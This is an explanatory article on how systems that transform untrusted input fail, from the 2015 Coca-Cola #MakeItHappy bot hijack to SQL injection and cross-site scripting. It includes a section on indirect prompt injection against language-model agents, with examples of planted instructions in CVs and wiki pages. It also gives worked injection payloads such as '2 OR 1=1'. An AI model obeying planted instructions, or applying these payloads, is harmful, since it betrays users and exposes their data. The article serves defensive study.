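# Automated transformation of untrusted input as a recurring security failure

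## What it means to transform untrusted input

Many computer systems accept text, images or audio from people their operators do not know, automatically convert the material into another form, and pass the result on. For example, a mail service condenses a message into a two-line summary, and a video site turns speech into captions. Most of these conversions are useful and harmless, but some cause harm, sometimes even when the software works exactly as its makers intended. In those cases, the output accurately reproduces the stranger's content, and people or programs then trust it more than they would have trusted the stranger.

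A shop's website that greets its customers by name is about the smallest system that transforms untrusted input. Suppose a banner reads "Welcome back, Maria". The name came in through a field on the sign-up form, an entry point that security engineers call a source. The server stored the name, a template (a page with blanks in it) supplied the words around it, and the browser drew the finished line in the shop's colours and typeface. Those steps are the transformation. The line then appears on a screen, where it can affect what a reader believes. That makes the screen a sink, the point where data has an effect that matters, although engineers usually use the term for more drastic effects, such as a payment or a deleted file.

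Maria's name is untrusted input, meaning data whose content could come from someone the system has no reason to trust. Nearly everyone types a real name, but the field accepts whatever anyone types, so every entry is untrusted, including the honest ones.

A transformation is any automatic step that turns input into a new form, such as drawing it on a page, transcribing it, resizing it, summarising it, or saving it as a note for later. It is faithful when it preserves the content its makers built it to preserve. A captioning program, for example, is faithful if it writes down the speaker's exact words, even when those words are slanderous.

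By the time the banner reaches the screen, it usually no longer shows that "Maria" came from the visitor and "Welcome back" from the shop. The record of where a piece of data came from, and of what went into making it, is its provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI systems, points out that provenance is narrower than justification, because a false note in a system's memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. A complete record would show that the note influenced the action, but not whether it should have.

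That separate matter is authority, meaning what a piece of data may bring about. Maria's entry may fill a blank in a greeting but may not set a price. Authority also includes how readily readers believe the data, so a sentence has more authority when they take it for the shop's own statement than when they see it in a stranger's handwriting.

Engineers also grade data on two scales, integrity (how far to trust it) and confidentiality (who may read it). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for securing AI systems. They label material from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. That pairing is convenient, but the scales are independent, so data can be confidential but untrusted, like a stranger's letter to a doctor, or public but trusted, like a government's tax table. Treating everything in a private repository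 as trusted is also a simplification, since a colleague's file may contain text copied from anywhere.

Sometimes people have good reason to trust data more than its origin warrants. A shop employee who reads customers' comments and picks one for the front page has made an endorsement, which is a deliberate, recorded decision to trust a piece of data more. Nobody made such a decision when the template printed Maria's name. In the prototypes that Microsoft describes, software can hold back an action until a person has reviewed it, and that person's approval is an endorsement. Microsoft also acknowledges that constant requests for approval make people less vigilant, so some recorded approvals will involve little judgement.

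### Speaker, form and authority

A conversion that keeps the content intact can still change who appears to be speaking, the content's form, and what the content may cause.

A transformation can change who appears to be speaking. Suppose the shop shows its newest customer's greeting to every visitor, and a customer enters, in place of a name, a sentence saying that the shop has gone bankrupt. The banner reproduces the sentence exactly, but because it appears on the shop's page in the shop's typeface, visitors reasonably conclude that the shop wrote it. Coca-Cola ran the same risk in 2015, when its automated replies turned strangers' words into pictures under the company's name.

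People and programs treat the same content differently depending on its form. A filter that searches text for slurs misses the same words in a picture. A browser displays some characters and treats others as part of the page's code, so an entry that is harmless in a database can run as a program once a template puts it on a page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes this confusion of data with instructions as a recurring problem behind many critical software flaws.

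Input can gain authority without any visible change. If the shop later writes a program that applies staff discounts based on the name in a customer's profile, someone can sign up under the manager's name and get the discount. The name has the same letters and format as before, but it now affects the price the customer is charged.

These changes often occur together, and none of them is harmful in itself. Converting a name to capital letters changes only its form. Maria's banner does change the apparent speaker, because a word she typed now appears to come from the shop. This is harmless when only she sees the banner, because she knows where the word came from.

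### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of misplaced authority. Hardy calls the story nearly true, and its events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into a form that a machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare's staff also had the compiler record statistics on which features of the programming language people used. These went to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX as well. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the file for the debugging notes. The compiler requested that the operating system open that file for writing.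 The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the request, and the debugging notes overwrote the billing records.

The compiler used its own right to alter that file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff. The compiler was supposed to rely on the licence when writing statistics and on the customer's permissions when writing debugging notes, but its programmers had no way to specify which applied in a request to open a file.

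The obvious repairs all fail. The compiler could have rejected file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good uses for such names. It could have rejected any name in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, which did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could have rejected only the billing file, but then somebody would have had to extend the list for every new sensitive file. All three repairs check the file name, but nothing was wrong with it. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence.

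Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer who has no capability for the billing records cannot give the compiler one.

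The compiler passed the file name along without changing its content or form, but the operating system treated the request as the compiler's own and handled it with the compiler's authority. This failure does not require an attacker, and Hardy does not record whether the customer meant any harm.

### Language models and agents

Tymshare's operating system enforced permissions, though it checked the wrong party's. With a language model there is less to enforce. A language model is a program that computes a likely continuation of a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Software assembles a prompt and translates it into a sequence of numbers, one for each token. The model then produces more numbers, which the software turns back into text. Everything in the prompt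 goes into that one sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any document the software has fetched. The common practice of fetching documents relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Developers mark each message with a role, such as user or tool (a tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to open a web page). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by role. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of application developers, then those of users. Tool results and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority". Under this ranking, a model may use information from a web page but may not follow instructions in it, unless someone with authority has delegated some to the page.

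This ranking describes how the model should behave, but a model can fail to follow it. As David C puts it, a model has no separate channels for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The role markers also may not show who wrote the words. In one Model Spec example, a user pastes in an article about productivity whose last line is a request for the assistant to search the user's email and forward what it finds. A stranger wrote that line, but it arrives in the user's message. OpenAI wants the assistant to summarise the article and ask the user about the odd request.

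Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role markers affect a model's internal state. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify each token's role from the model's internal activity. The training passages were identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so only the markers distinguished one role from another. The researchers then wrapped real users' messages in the marker for tool results. If the markers had governed the model's internal state, the probes should have classified the messages as tool text. In four models they classified them as user text instead, with average probabilities between 76 and 88 percent, which shows that wording alone can make a model register tool text as the user's. Attacks also succeeded more often when the model registered the planted command as user text. In 1,000 attempts to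 make a model send out a secret file, the success rate was 2 percent where the command registered least as user text and 70 percent where it registered most.

How this happens is less certain. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, could also read roles from models' internal states, and their readings held up when content and format changed. So the model may well distinguish instructions from data without that distinction reliably controlling its next action. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest models could differ.

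A language model that only writes text can mislead its reader, but an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools, can do more damage because its tools may run commands, change files or send messages. The model only emits tokens, and the ordinary program code around it, called the harness, does everything else. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the harness's parts as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails.

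In Bolin's account of the loop, the harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One task can involve hundreds of such rounds. The model retains nothing between rounds, so the harness resends the instructions and past actions each time. A stranger's web page, once appended, therefore stays in the prompt with the user's request through later rounds. Engineers can also impose fixed rules in the harness, because no requested action happens until the harness performs it.

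Early research on hostile prompts assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead leave instructions in material that a system would later fetch for somebody else, so that the model would follow them in place of its user's wishes. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter wanted the CV as evidence about the candidate, but the model follows the hidden line as if it were an order from the recruiter.

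Planted text can take forms other than instructions, which are the best-known case. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to prompts that mix several components with no enforced boundary between them, so a model may treat an attacker's data as a different component.

David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can repair a program like Hardy's compiler, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit what a successful attack can do. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT's confidential data fail because the model refuses. But one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. OpenAI's analysis uses the same terms as the banner. An attacker needs a source,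 which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

Users often want to give outside text some authority, so denying it all authority, though simple, would not serve them. In another of the Model Spec's examples, an employee asks the assistant to carry out the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. The request is sensible, and following the page would usually be right. In this case, though, an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The page reaches the model by the same route, and with the same authority from the employee, whether or not it has been altered. Something else must therefore distinguish benign transformations of a stranger's content from those that launder it, leading people or programs to treat it as coming from a more trusted source.

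## Coca-Cola's text-to-art replies, 2015

Coca-Cola's Twitter campaign of February 2015 is a useful first case because the software was simple and worked as its makers intended. It could only affect what people read on the company's account; it could not delete files or leak secrets.

The campaign began on 1 February with a 60-second television advertisement during the Super Bowl, the American football championship game. In the advertisement, a bottle of Coke spills into a room full of servers, and cruel messages all over the internet turn kind. That evening Coca-Cola invited Twitter users to do the same by replying to a negative tweet with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. Wieden+Kennedy's *Non-Alcoholic Sparkling Beverage* (2015), an awards entry by the advertising agency behind the campaign, describes how the agency's bot, a program that posts automatically, then turned the text of the negative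 tweet into ASCII art, a drawing made of typed characters. The drawing was made from the tweet's own words, which people could still read.

@CocaCola then posted the picture as a reply. *Coke Ends #MakeItHappy Campaign After Gawker’s Hitler Trolling* (Feldman, 2015) reproduces some of these replies. Each one told the user who had supplied the hashtag, "We turned the hate you found into something happy", and asked for a retweet.

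The system was designed for one person to find a nasty tweet that another had written. The finder, not the software, judged whether the tweet was negative, and could also be its author.

### From the slogan to the suspension

Caity Weaver, a writer at the gossip and news site Gawker, noticed that this could be exploited. Read, Gawker's editor at the time, recalled years later that Weaver tested it with the "Fourteen Words", a white-nationalist slogan about securing a future for white children. @CocaCola sent the slogan back in the shape of a balloon dog. The Celebrity Cafe's *Coca-Cola pulls #MakeItHappy Twitter campaign* (2015) dates this to Monday 2 February. It is a weak source, since it misattributes the slogan to Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, but the date fits the rest of the sequence.

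Most press accounts describe the animal as a dog, including the one by Read, who published the screenshot, but Gayle's *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt* calls it a mouse. The accounts also disagree about who sent the slogan, which matters more to the case. The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015) reports only that Gawker noticed the slogan, which implies that someone else found the flaw first. The New Daily's *Coke tricked into tweeting Nazi propaganda* (2015) traced the slogan to Weaver's account that same week, and Read confirms this. Both the slogan and what followed were therefore deliberate tests by Gawker.

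Adam Pash, who ran Gawker's Editorial Labs, next built a bot called @MeinCoke. It tweeted the opening of *Mein Kampf* line by line, then used the hashtag to point Coca-Cola's bot to its own tweets. According to The Guardian, @CocaCola published the results for a couple of hours on the morning of Tuesday 3 February. The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015) gives "several hours", and Read, who admits to a hazy memory of the order of events, puts it at about half a day. The last line @CocaCola published was a sentence about Hitler's father, in the shape of a pirate ship with an eyepatch.

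Coca-Cola's account then stopped answering @MeinCoke but apparently kept answering other users, since some of the replies to them that Feldman reproduced are dated 4 February. The company may have blocked Gawker's account first and only later decided that the campaign was the problem. It suspended the pictures on the afternoon of Wednesday 4 February, as Marketing Dive's *Coca-Cola scores event marketing trifecta on mobile with #MakeItHappy campaign* reported, while the television advertisement and a petition of smiling photographs on Instagram continued. Coca-Cola also deleted the tweets.

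### Was anyone checking?

The public record does not show whether the campaign had a word filter or a person who approved the pictures. Coca-Cola's launch announcement mentions neither. Wieden+Kennedy (2015), in a second awards entry, describes a "war room" on the day of the game and says the campaign converted 26,000 negative tweets into happy images, but mentions no check on them. O'Reilly, in *Coke pulls #MakeItHappy Twitter campaign*, asked the company whether the campaign would return with stricter filters and reported no answer. ClickZ's *Coca-Cola Duped Into Tweeting Racist Content* refers to a breach of Coca-Cola's filters but gives no evidence that the filters existed.

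The software probably published whatever came in, and staff looked at the account afterwards, which is also the order of events in The Drum's report. Otherwise, a filter must have let through a well-known racist slogan, or a reviewer must have approved a couple of hours of *Mein Kampf*.

Checking by hand would have been expensive but possible. If the agency's 26,000 pictures cover the whole campaign, which lasted a little under three days, the average was about six a minute. One person who needed ten seconds for each could have kept up with that average, although surely not with the rush during the game. The New Daily compares the campaign with one by Telstra, an Australian telephone company that put Valentine's messages on a billboard in Melbourne. Telstra received more than 30,000 messages a year, used a program to remove those with rude words, and had people read the rest. But Telstra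 could take its time, whereas Coca-Cola's Twitter replies would have lost most of their point if they had arrived the next day.

### The limits of a word filter

The Forward's *How Coke Made Hitler ‘Happy’* reprints the passage that Coca-Cola's account published. The passage contains no slurs and neither "Hitler" nor "Nazi". The most obvious word to block is "Reich", which occurs three times. A good word filter that blocked "Reich" would have stopped those lines, along with any tweet about a person named Reich, but let most of the others through.

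The final line reads "My father was a civil servant who fulfilled his duties very conscientiously". Many people could truthfully write that about their own fathers. It is objectionable because Hitler wrote it in *Mein Kampf*, but the sentence does not mention its source, so no list of forbidden words can detect it.

Splitting the book into tweets made its content harder to filter. A tweet could hold only 140 characters, so @MeinCoke sent long sentences in pieces. One of the resulting pictures contained the words "a task to which we should devote our lives". The task was the union of Germany and Austria, which was named in an earlier piece. On its own, the line looked harmless. A filter that examined each tweet separately would have had only fragments to assess, as would a human reviewer who saw only the words.

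The useful clues were in who sent the tweets and how. The account had "Mein" in its name and, as O'Reilly noted, went by the initials "A.H." It sent one line after another and tagged each one itself. A reviewer who saw this could have worked out the joke within a few tweets, and even a crude limit on how often one account could use the bot would have cut the exchange short.

Readers also needed the context to see the problem. A follower of @CocaCola who saw only the pirate ship would have found nothing wrong with it. The pictures became embarrassing when Gawker laid them out in order under a headline that named the book. Passing the pirate ship would have been the correct result for a filter checking that sentence, but Coca-Cola would still have published part of *Mein Kampf*.

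The slogan was explicit, so a filter could have recognised it if somebody had thought to list it. But the campaign asked for hateful tweets, and a filter strict enough to keep out racism would also have kept out much of what Coca-Cola had invited. The bot changed the form of each message and kept every word, though the company seems to have assumed that a cheerful shape would replace the nasty message. ClickZ complained that Coca-Cola had in effect built a machine to animate online harassment and then ignored it.

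Coca-Cola did have experience with word filters from Share a Coke, a promotion that lets customers order bottles with a name on the label. O'Reilly reports that its long list of blocked words included "gay" on the South African website until customers objected. Later in 2015, Read tried to order bottles with the names of leading Nazis. The website refused "Hitler" but accepted "Himmler" and "Goering". It also refused "Osama" but accepted "Usama".

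The same tool had problems again in June 2021, when tests by The Daily Dot (2021) found that it blocked "Black lives matter" but allowed "blue lives matter", and blocked "slavery" but allowed "forced labor". Users had reported on the Monday that it accepted "Nazis". By Tuesday it rejected that word but still accepted "Nazis rule". These results come from a website preview, and The Daily Dot could not tell whether anyone screened orders before printing. Still, the Share a Coke list had the same weakness as a ban on file names at Tymshare, because somebody had to keep extending it. It also blocked legitimate phrases.

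### Whose words were they?

In its first statement, Coca-Cola called Gawker's bot "a perfect example of the pervasive online negativity" that the campaign was meant to address. In a second statement, printed in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, spokeswoman Lauren Thompson called the content appalling and accused Gawker of having "made it a mission to break the system".

The first statement has some merit. Gawker chose the text and automated its delivery, and ClickZ reports that some of the site's own readers accused it of perpetuating racism. Abe Foxman, then head of the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, told JTA (2015) that the episode revealed how pervasive the problem was and that abandoning the campaign would be a mistake. Skepchick's *Why Trolling Brands Is Different from Threatening People* (2015) rejected Coca-Cola's comparison, arguing that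 a company that falls for a prank is not in the position of a person who receives abuse. Even if Coca-Cola was right about Gawker's conduct, that would not explain why its own account had published the lines.

Thompson's charge is harder to defend because Gawker followed the instructions in the launch announcement and did not break anything. The bot drew each line correctly, so the transformation was faithful in the sense used in the first section.

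Read argued in the original Gawker post that the stunt was "not particularly different from asking for a retweet", but it differed in at least two ways. A retweet shows the original author's name next to the words, while Coca-Cola's replies put the words into a new picture under the company's name, and their text mentioned only the user who had supplied the hashtag. A celebrity also decides whether to retweet, which makes a retweet something like an endorsement, whereas nobody at Coca-Cola was in a position to decline. Read later conceded this, writing that Weaver had noticed the campaign let anyone "essentially force" Coca-Cola's account to tweet what they liked.

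Coca-Cola published the words to an account with 2.8 million followers and asked people to pass them on, but it did not assert them. The caption called the source text hate, and journalists wrote that Gawker had tricked or duped the company, so they plainly did not take the slogan for Coca-Cola's opinion. Read's announcement that Coca-Cola was a white-nationalist organisation was a joke that works only because nobody would believe it. The Forward quotes Read's more careful and accurate statement that Coca-Cola "had republished a portion of Mein Kampf".

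How much the caption helped is debatable. It told readers that the words came from somewhere else, which is more than many systems do, including some that publish summaries in a provider's name. But the bot attached the same line to whatever it received. It labelled a remark about a conscientious civil servant "hate" without examining it, and the caption did not indicate that the remark came from the book. Anyone could also share the picture, a racist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog, without the caption.

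The campaign therefore gave strangers' text Coca-Cola's audience and cheerful presentation, but little of the company's credibility. That was enough to make Coca-Cola withdraw the pictures within three days.

### Jerseys, autographs and Tay

The New England Patriots, an American football team, had made a similar mistake three months earlier, even though they had a filter. On 13 November 2014 the team celebrated its millionth Twitter follower by offering a picture of a personalised jersey to anyone who retweeted its announcement. Software put each user's Twitter name on the back, much as the shop's template did with Maria's. One user's name contained a racist slur, and the team's account published a picture of a jersey with that name on it. Digiday's *5 of the biggest bot fails by brands on Twitter* (2015) reports that the post stayed up for more than an hour and collected nearly 1,500 retweets.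 The next day the team tweeted an apology, reproduced by Marketing Dive, that said "Our filtering system failed".

The apology does not explain how the filter failed. Talking Points Memo's *New England Patriots Apologize For Sending Out N-Word In Twitter Promo* shows that the name ran the slur together with other words and added an extra letter, which a filter that compares whole words would miss. This case was still easier than the *Mein Kampf* one, because anyone who glanced at the jersey would have recognised the slur without knowing who had sent it. A better filter or a brief human check would therefore have been enough.

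In August 2014, the sportswear company Puma generated digital cards that combined the Twitter names of fans who used a hashtag with the autographs of athletes it sponsored. According to Digiday, pranksters obtained a card on which the signature of the German footballer Marco Reus accompanied a message thanking cocaine. Coca-Cola's caption at least indicated that someone had found the words elsewhere. A signature means that the signatory stands behind the text, so every Puma card, including those for fans who used their real names, falsely presented its message as the athlete's own.

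In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was soon posting racist remarks. Fortune (2016) named Coca-Cola's bot as a forerunner and took both as warnings about opening simple AI to a social network. The comparison fits one part of Tay's behaviour. When a user told it "repeat after me", Tay would post the sentence that followed, so a stranger's words appeared under Tay's name much as they had under Coca-Cola's, but without a caption that called them hate. Tay also composed its own replies, so it could still have produced offensive sentences if Microsoft had removed the repeat function.

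## Command injection in databases and web pages

In command injection, input that should be handled as data becomes part of a command to a database or browser. This can expose every customer's records, whereas Coca-Cola's bot and Tay could only show a stranger's words to readers. Rutgers University's course notes *Command Injection* contrast it with attacks that overwrite a computer's memory, which change which code runs. Command injection leaves the code intact but changes the commands it issues.

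Computer scientists have formally defined command injection, and engineers have an effective fix for it in databases. Both the definition and the fix rely on database commands having a grammar.

### One query, three inputs

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, describe an online shop that stores its customers' credit cards. When a customer asks to see saved cards of one type, the shop's program builds a query by joining fixed text to two inputs:

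```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts
WHERE uname='NAME' AND cardtype=TYPE
```

The query returns the card number from every row of the accounts table where the user name and the card type both match. Single quotation marks show where text begins and ends, and numbers don't need them. Su and Wassermann trace the flaw to a mismatch between the shop's program, which handles the query as a string of characters, and the database, which parses it to work out its grammatical structure.

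If the inputs are John and 2, the database returns John's cards of type 2.

A customer called O'Brian gets an error because the query contains `uname='O'Brian'`. The database reads the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name, finds the letters "Brian" where SQL's grammar doesn't allow them, and rejects the query. Programmers usually prevent this by escaping, which means rewriting a character so that the next program reads it as plain text. In SQL they double the apostrophe, and the database reads `'O''Brian'` as a name with one apostrophe.

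The shop's program escapes both inputs in this way, but that does not protect the card type, which has no quotation marks around it. The page offers a menu of card types, yet anyone can send the server something that is not on the menu. The textbook attack is to send `2 OR 1=1`. It contains no apostrophe, so escaping leaves it alone, and the query becomes:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts
WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1
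```

AND takes precedence over OR in SQL, so the condition matches a row if it belongs to John and has card type 2, or if one equals one. The second test is always true, so the database returns every card number in the table.

A parse tree shows the difference. This is a simplified tree for the normal condition, with the customer's input between « and »:

```
condition
├── comparison
│   ├── uname
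│   ├── =
│   └── '«John»'
├── AND
└── comparison
    ├── cardtype
    ├── =
    └── «2»
```

With the malicious input, the same template produces this:

```
condition
├── condition
│   ├── comparison
│   │   ├── uname
│   │   ├── =
│   │   └── '«John»'
│   ├── AND
│   └── comparison
│       ├── cardtype
│       ├── =
│       └── «2
├── OR
└── comparison
    ├── 1
    ├── =
    └── 1»
```

In the normal tree, each input sits at the end of one branch. In the second tree, the card type takes up the end of one branch, all of another, and the OR that is now the top-level operator of the whole condition.

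Su and Wassermann cite a news report about a major university whose login page for applicants had much the same weakness. An attacker could have retrieved the personal details of any of several hundred thousand people, and the university had to warn everyone in the database.

### Two definitions of an attack

Su and Wassermann used the difference between the two trees to write what they describe as the first formal definition of command injection. A grammar consists of terminals, which are the words and symbols of the language, and non-terminals, which are the categories they form, such as "comparison". The programmer chooses a set *U* of terminals and non-terminals that are allowed as input. An input is a valid syntactic form if some node of the tree belongs to *U* and covers exactly that input. A query is an attack if it parses and at least one of its inputs, after any escaping, appears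 in it without being a valid syntactic form.

The input `2` passes, because one number node covers it. The input `2 OR 1=1` fails, because no node covers it exactly. The smallest node containing all of it is the whole condition, which also contains text the shop wrote. O'Brian's unescaped name is a bug rather than an attack under this definition, because the query does not parse. Whether input is acceptable also depends on its place in the tree, so the SQL words for deleting a table are acceptable between quotation marks, where they are just a name.

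Programmers can choose *U* to permit more than single values. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users save and reuse whole search conditions. A condition that is always true does no harm there, because it only leaves the list of bug reports unfiltered.

Su and Wassermann built SqlCheck, which puts markers around every input and carries them through the program into the finished query. It then parses the query with a modified grammar that allows markers only around permitted kinds of syntax-tree node. If the query parses, SqlCheck removes the markers and sends it to the database. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, and a check took about three milliseconds. Another research group had compiled the attacks from real reports and had not designed them to defeat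 SqlCheck. The markers were random four-letter strings, and Su and Wassermann acknowledge that an attacker could search for them and forge them. Attackers now forge the role labels in AI prompts in a similar way.

Ray and Ligatti (2012) argue in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* that a change in a query's structure is the wrong test for injection. They divide the query's symbols into values and code. A value is an expression with nothing left to compute, such as 2, 'John' or TRUE, and it must be closed, meaning that it contains no variable the database still has to look up. Any symbol that cannot belong to a closed value is code. An injection occurs exactly when at least one symbol copied from untrusted input, called a "tainted" symbol, serves as code. In their notation, a query *p* = σ₁…σₙ contains an injection if and only if tainted(σᵢ) and Code(*p*, *i*) both hold for some *i*.

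The definitions agree about `2 OR 1=1`, because OR is code and also breaks the tree, but they disagree about other inputs:

| Template and input | What the query does | Su and Wassermann | Ray and Ligatti |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cardtype=` followed by `2 OR 1=1` | Matches every row | Attack | Attack |
| `pin=` followed by `exit()` | Runs a function on the database | Accepted if *U* includes function calls | Attack |
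| `password=` followed by `password` | Compares a column with itself | Accepted if *U* includes names | Attack |
| `filename='…'`, filled with "report", a dot from the template, and "pdf" | Looks up one file name | Attack | Accepted |

The file name is the clearest case of disagreement, because no choice of *U* removes it. The user typed two harmless fragments, but a single node covers "report", the dot and "pdf", so neither fragment has its own node and SqlCheck would block an ordinary request.

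The password example shows the opposite error, a missed attack. The input is a single word and fills a single node, yet it makes the condition true for every row that has a password. Su and Wassermann permitted literals, names and arithmetic expressions in their own tests, so their policy would accept a column name, though a stricter *U* would block it. Ray and Ligatti reply that engineers have no obvious way to know which categories to permit, and that the same category can be harmless in one place and code in another. For example, the number 40 is a value in a comparison but code in a command that creates a column 40 characters wide.

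Ray and Ligatti's definition is better at separating code from data, but it does not account for whether the user is allowed to enter code. Under this definition, every query an administrator types into phpMyAdmin, a tool made for typing queries, is an injection. Ray and Ligatti accept this because they want a definition that does not depend on anyone's intentions.

Buro and Mastroeni object in *Abstract Code Injection* that whether an input is an attack depends on what the programmer intended. In their first example, a music service lets each free user add one song a month from a list of five hits. The program copies the song's number into a query, so a user who sends several numbers gets several songs. In their second, a document library copies a user's list of numbers into a nearly identical query, but its users may download as many files as they like. A list of numbers is an attack on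 the music service but normal use of the library, so no fixed definition that looks only at the query can be right about both. Buro and Mastroeni propose that programmers specify which results are safe.

As their objection shows, both older definitions are limited because they detect only input that becomes code. The customer in the first section signed up under the manager's name and received a staff discount. The name was a valid value, and no parse tree would have shown that it had too much authority.

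### Parsing the command first

Ray and Ligatti also proved that, in a simplified version of SQL, any program that always copies an input into its query without inspecting it is open to injection. They did this by constructing, for each kind of value the input could be part of, an input that breaks out of that value. Moving the input to a different place in the query template therefore doesn't prevent injection.

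The standard fix is the parameterised query, which keeps the input out of the command. The shop's program first sends the database a command with placeholders for the name and the card type. The database parses this command into a tree. The program then sends the two inputs separately, and the database uses each one as the value for its placeholder. Because the tree is complete before the input arrives, the input cannot change the command's structure.

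O'Brian can now see his cards without anyone doubling the apostrophe in his name. If an attacker sends `2 OR 1=1`, the database compares all eight characters with the card type as one value, so the OR has no effect. Some databases reject the value because it is not a number. MySQL, which the example shop uses, converts it to the number 2 and returns the named customer's cards of type 2. Either way, the attacker no longer gets every card in the table.

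This repair does not suit every program, because a placeholder can hold only a value. Su and Wassermann note that it does not extend to applications like Bugzilla that store and reuse parts of queries. A placeholder also cannot stand for a column name, so a shop that lets customers choose how to sort products has to check their choice against a list of permitted columns. In the music service, a placeholder would stop a user from sending several numbers, because it holds one value, but not from sending a single number that was never among the five hits.

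SQL injection took a long time to recede, even though a good fix was available. According to David C, researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, software came with safer defaults, and he now considers the flaw rare in websites.

### Escaping for the right place

Web pages have a related flaw called cross-site scripting. An attacker enters text that a website later includes in a page, and a visitor's browser runs part of that text as a program. Because the program runs as part of the page, it can read what the visitor sees and act under the visitor's account. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, calls the name a misnomer. The name comes from early attacks that stole data from one site through another, but it now covers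 the injection of almost any content.

In one of Su and Wassermann's examples, an auction site turns each item number into a link. A seller enters an item number that closes the link's code early and continues with a script that sends a visitor's login cookie to the seller. Their definition covers this case too, because the seller's first character completes a piece of code that the website started.

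A server cannot easily use placeholders in web pages, because the browser receives and parses the template and the input as one text. Developers rely on escaping instead, and the correct escaping depends on where the input appears in the page. The apostrophe in O'Brian is harmless in the sentence "Welcome back, O'Brian". But if the template puts the name in a label that appears when the mouse rests on a link, the code may read `title='O'Brian'`. The browser then ends the label after the O and treats the rest as further settings for the link. O'Brian's name only spoils the label, but an attacker could enter a name containing a setting that runs a script.

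Suppose the shop also lets customers list their own websites, and one enters an address that starts with `javascript:` instead of `https:`. The address does nothing when displayed as text, but if the page uses it as a link, the browser runs whatever follows the colon when somebody clicks. Escaping for ordinary page text does not help, because it replaces characters such as angle brackets, and the address need not contain any. Manico (2019), in *Why are we talking about XSS in 2019*, therefore lists a separate defence for each place, including different encodings for page text, values in scripts and parts of an address. For whole addresses from strangers, Manico recommends checking what kind of address it is.

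Few programmers will choose the right escaping every time, so some template software chooses it for them. *Package template*, the documentation for a library in the Go programming language, describes software that parses the template, works out the context of each blank and adds the appropriate escaping. In one example, a search term appears in both the address and the visible text of a link, and the library escapes it differently in each place. The library parses the template without the untrusted text, as a database does with a parameterised query. But the browser still has to parse the finished page, which includes that text, so the protection depends on the library correctly predicting how the browser will parse it.

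### Changes after the check

A program can check its input carefully and still fail if a later step changes that input. Decoding is the simplest case. Web software often writes characters as codes, such as a backslash and a number for an apostrophe. If a filter looks for apostrophes before the text is decoded, it misses the coded one, and decoding then turns the code back into an apostrophe.

Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues (2013), in *mXSS Attacks*, found that several browsers decoded characters in style sheets, the rules that set a page's fonts and colours. The standard let developers write a quotation mark as a code so that it would not end a piece of text. When a script read part of the page and put it back, these browsers replaced the code with a real quotation mark. A character encoded twice lost one layer of encoding each time, so a filter that decoded its input once before checking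 it could still miss the character.

Storing input can also undo its escaping, which makes an attack called second-order injection possible. When O'Brian signs up, the shop's program doubles his apostrophe so that the database will accept the command. The database stores the name with a single apostrophe, because the second one was only part of the command's grammar. Months later, another program reads the name and copies it into a new query. Its programmer may not escape the name, because it comes from the shop's own database. If an attacker chose the name, it then acts as code.

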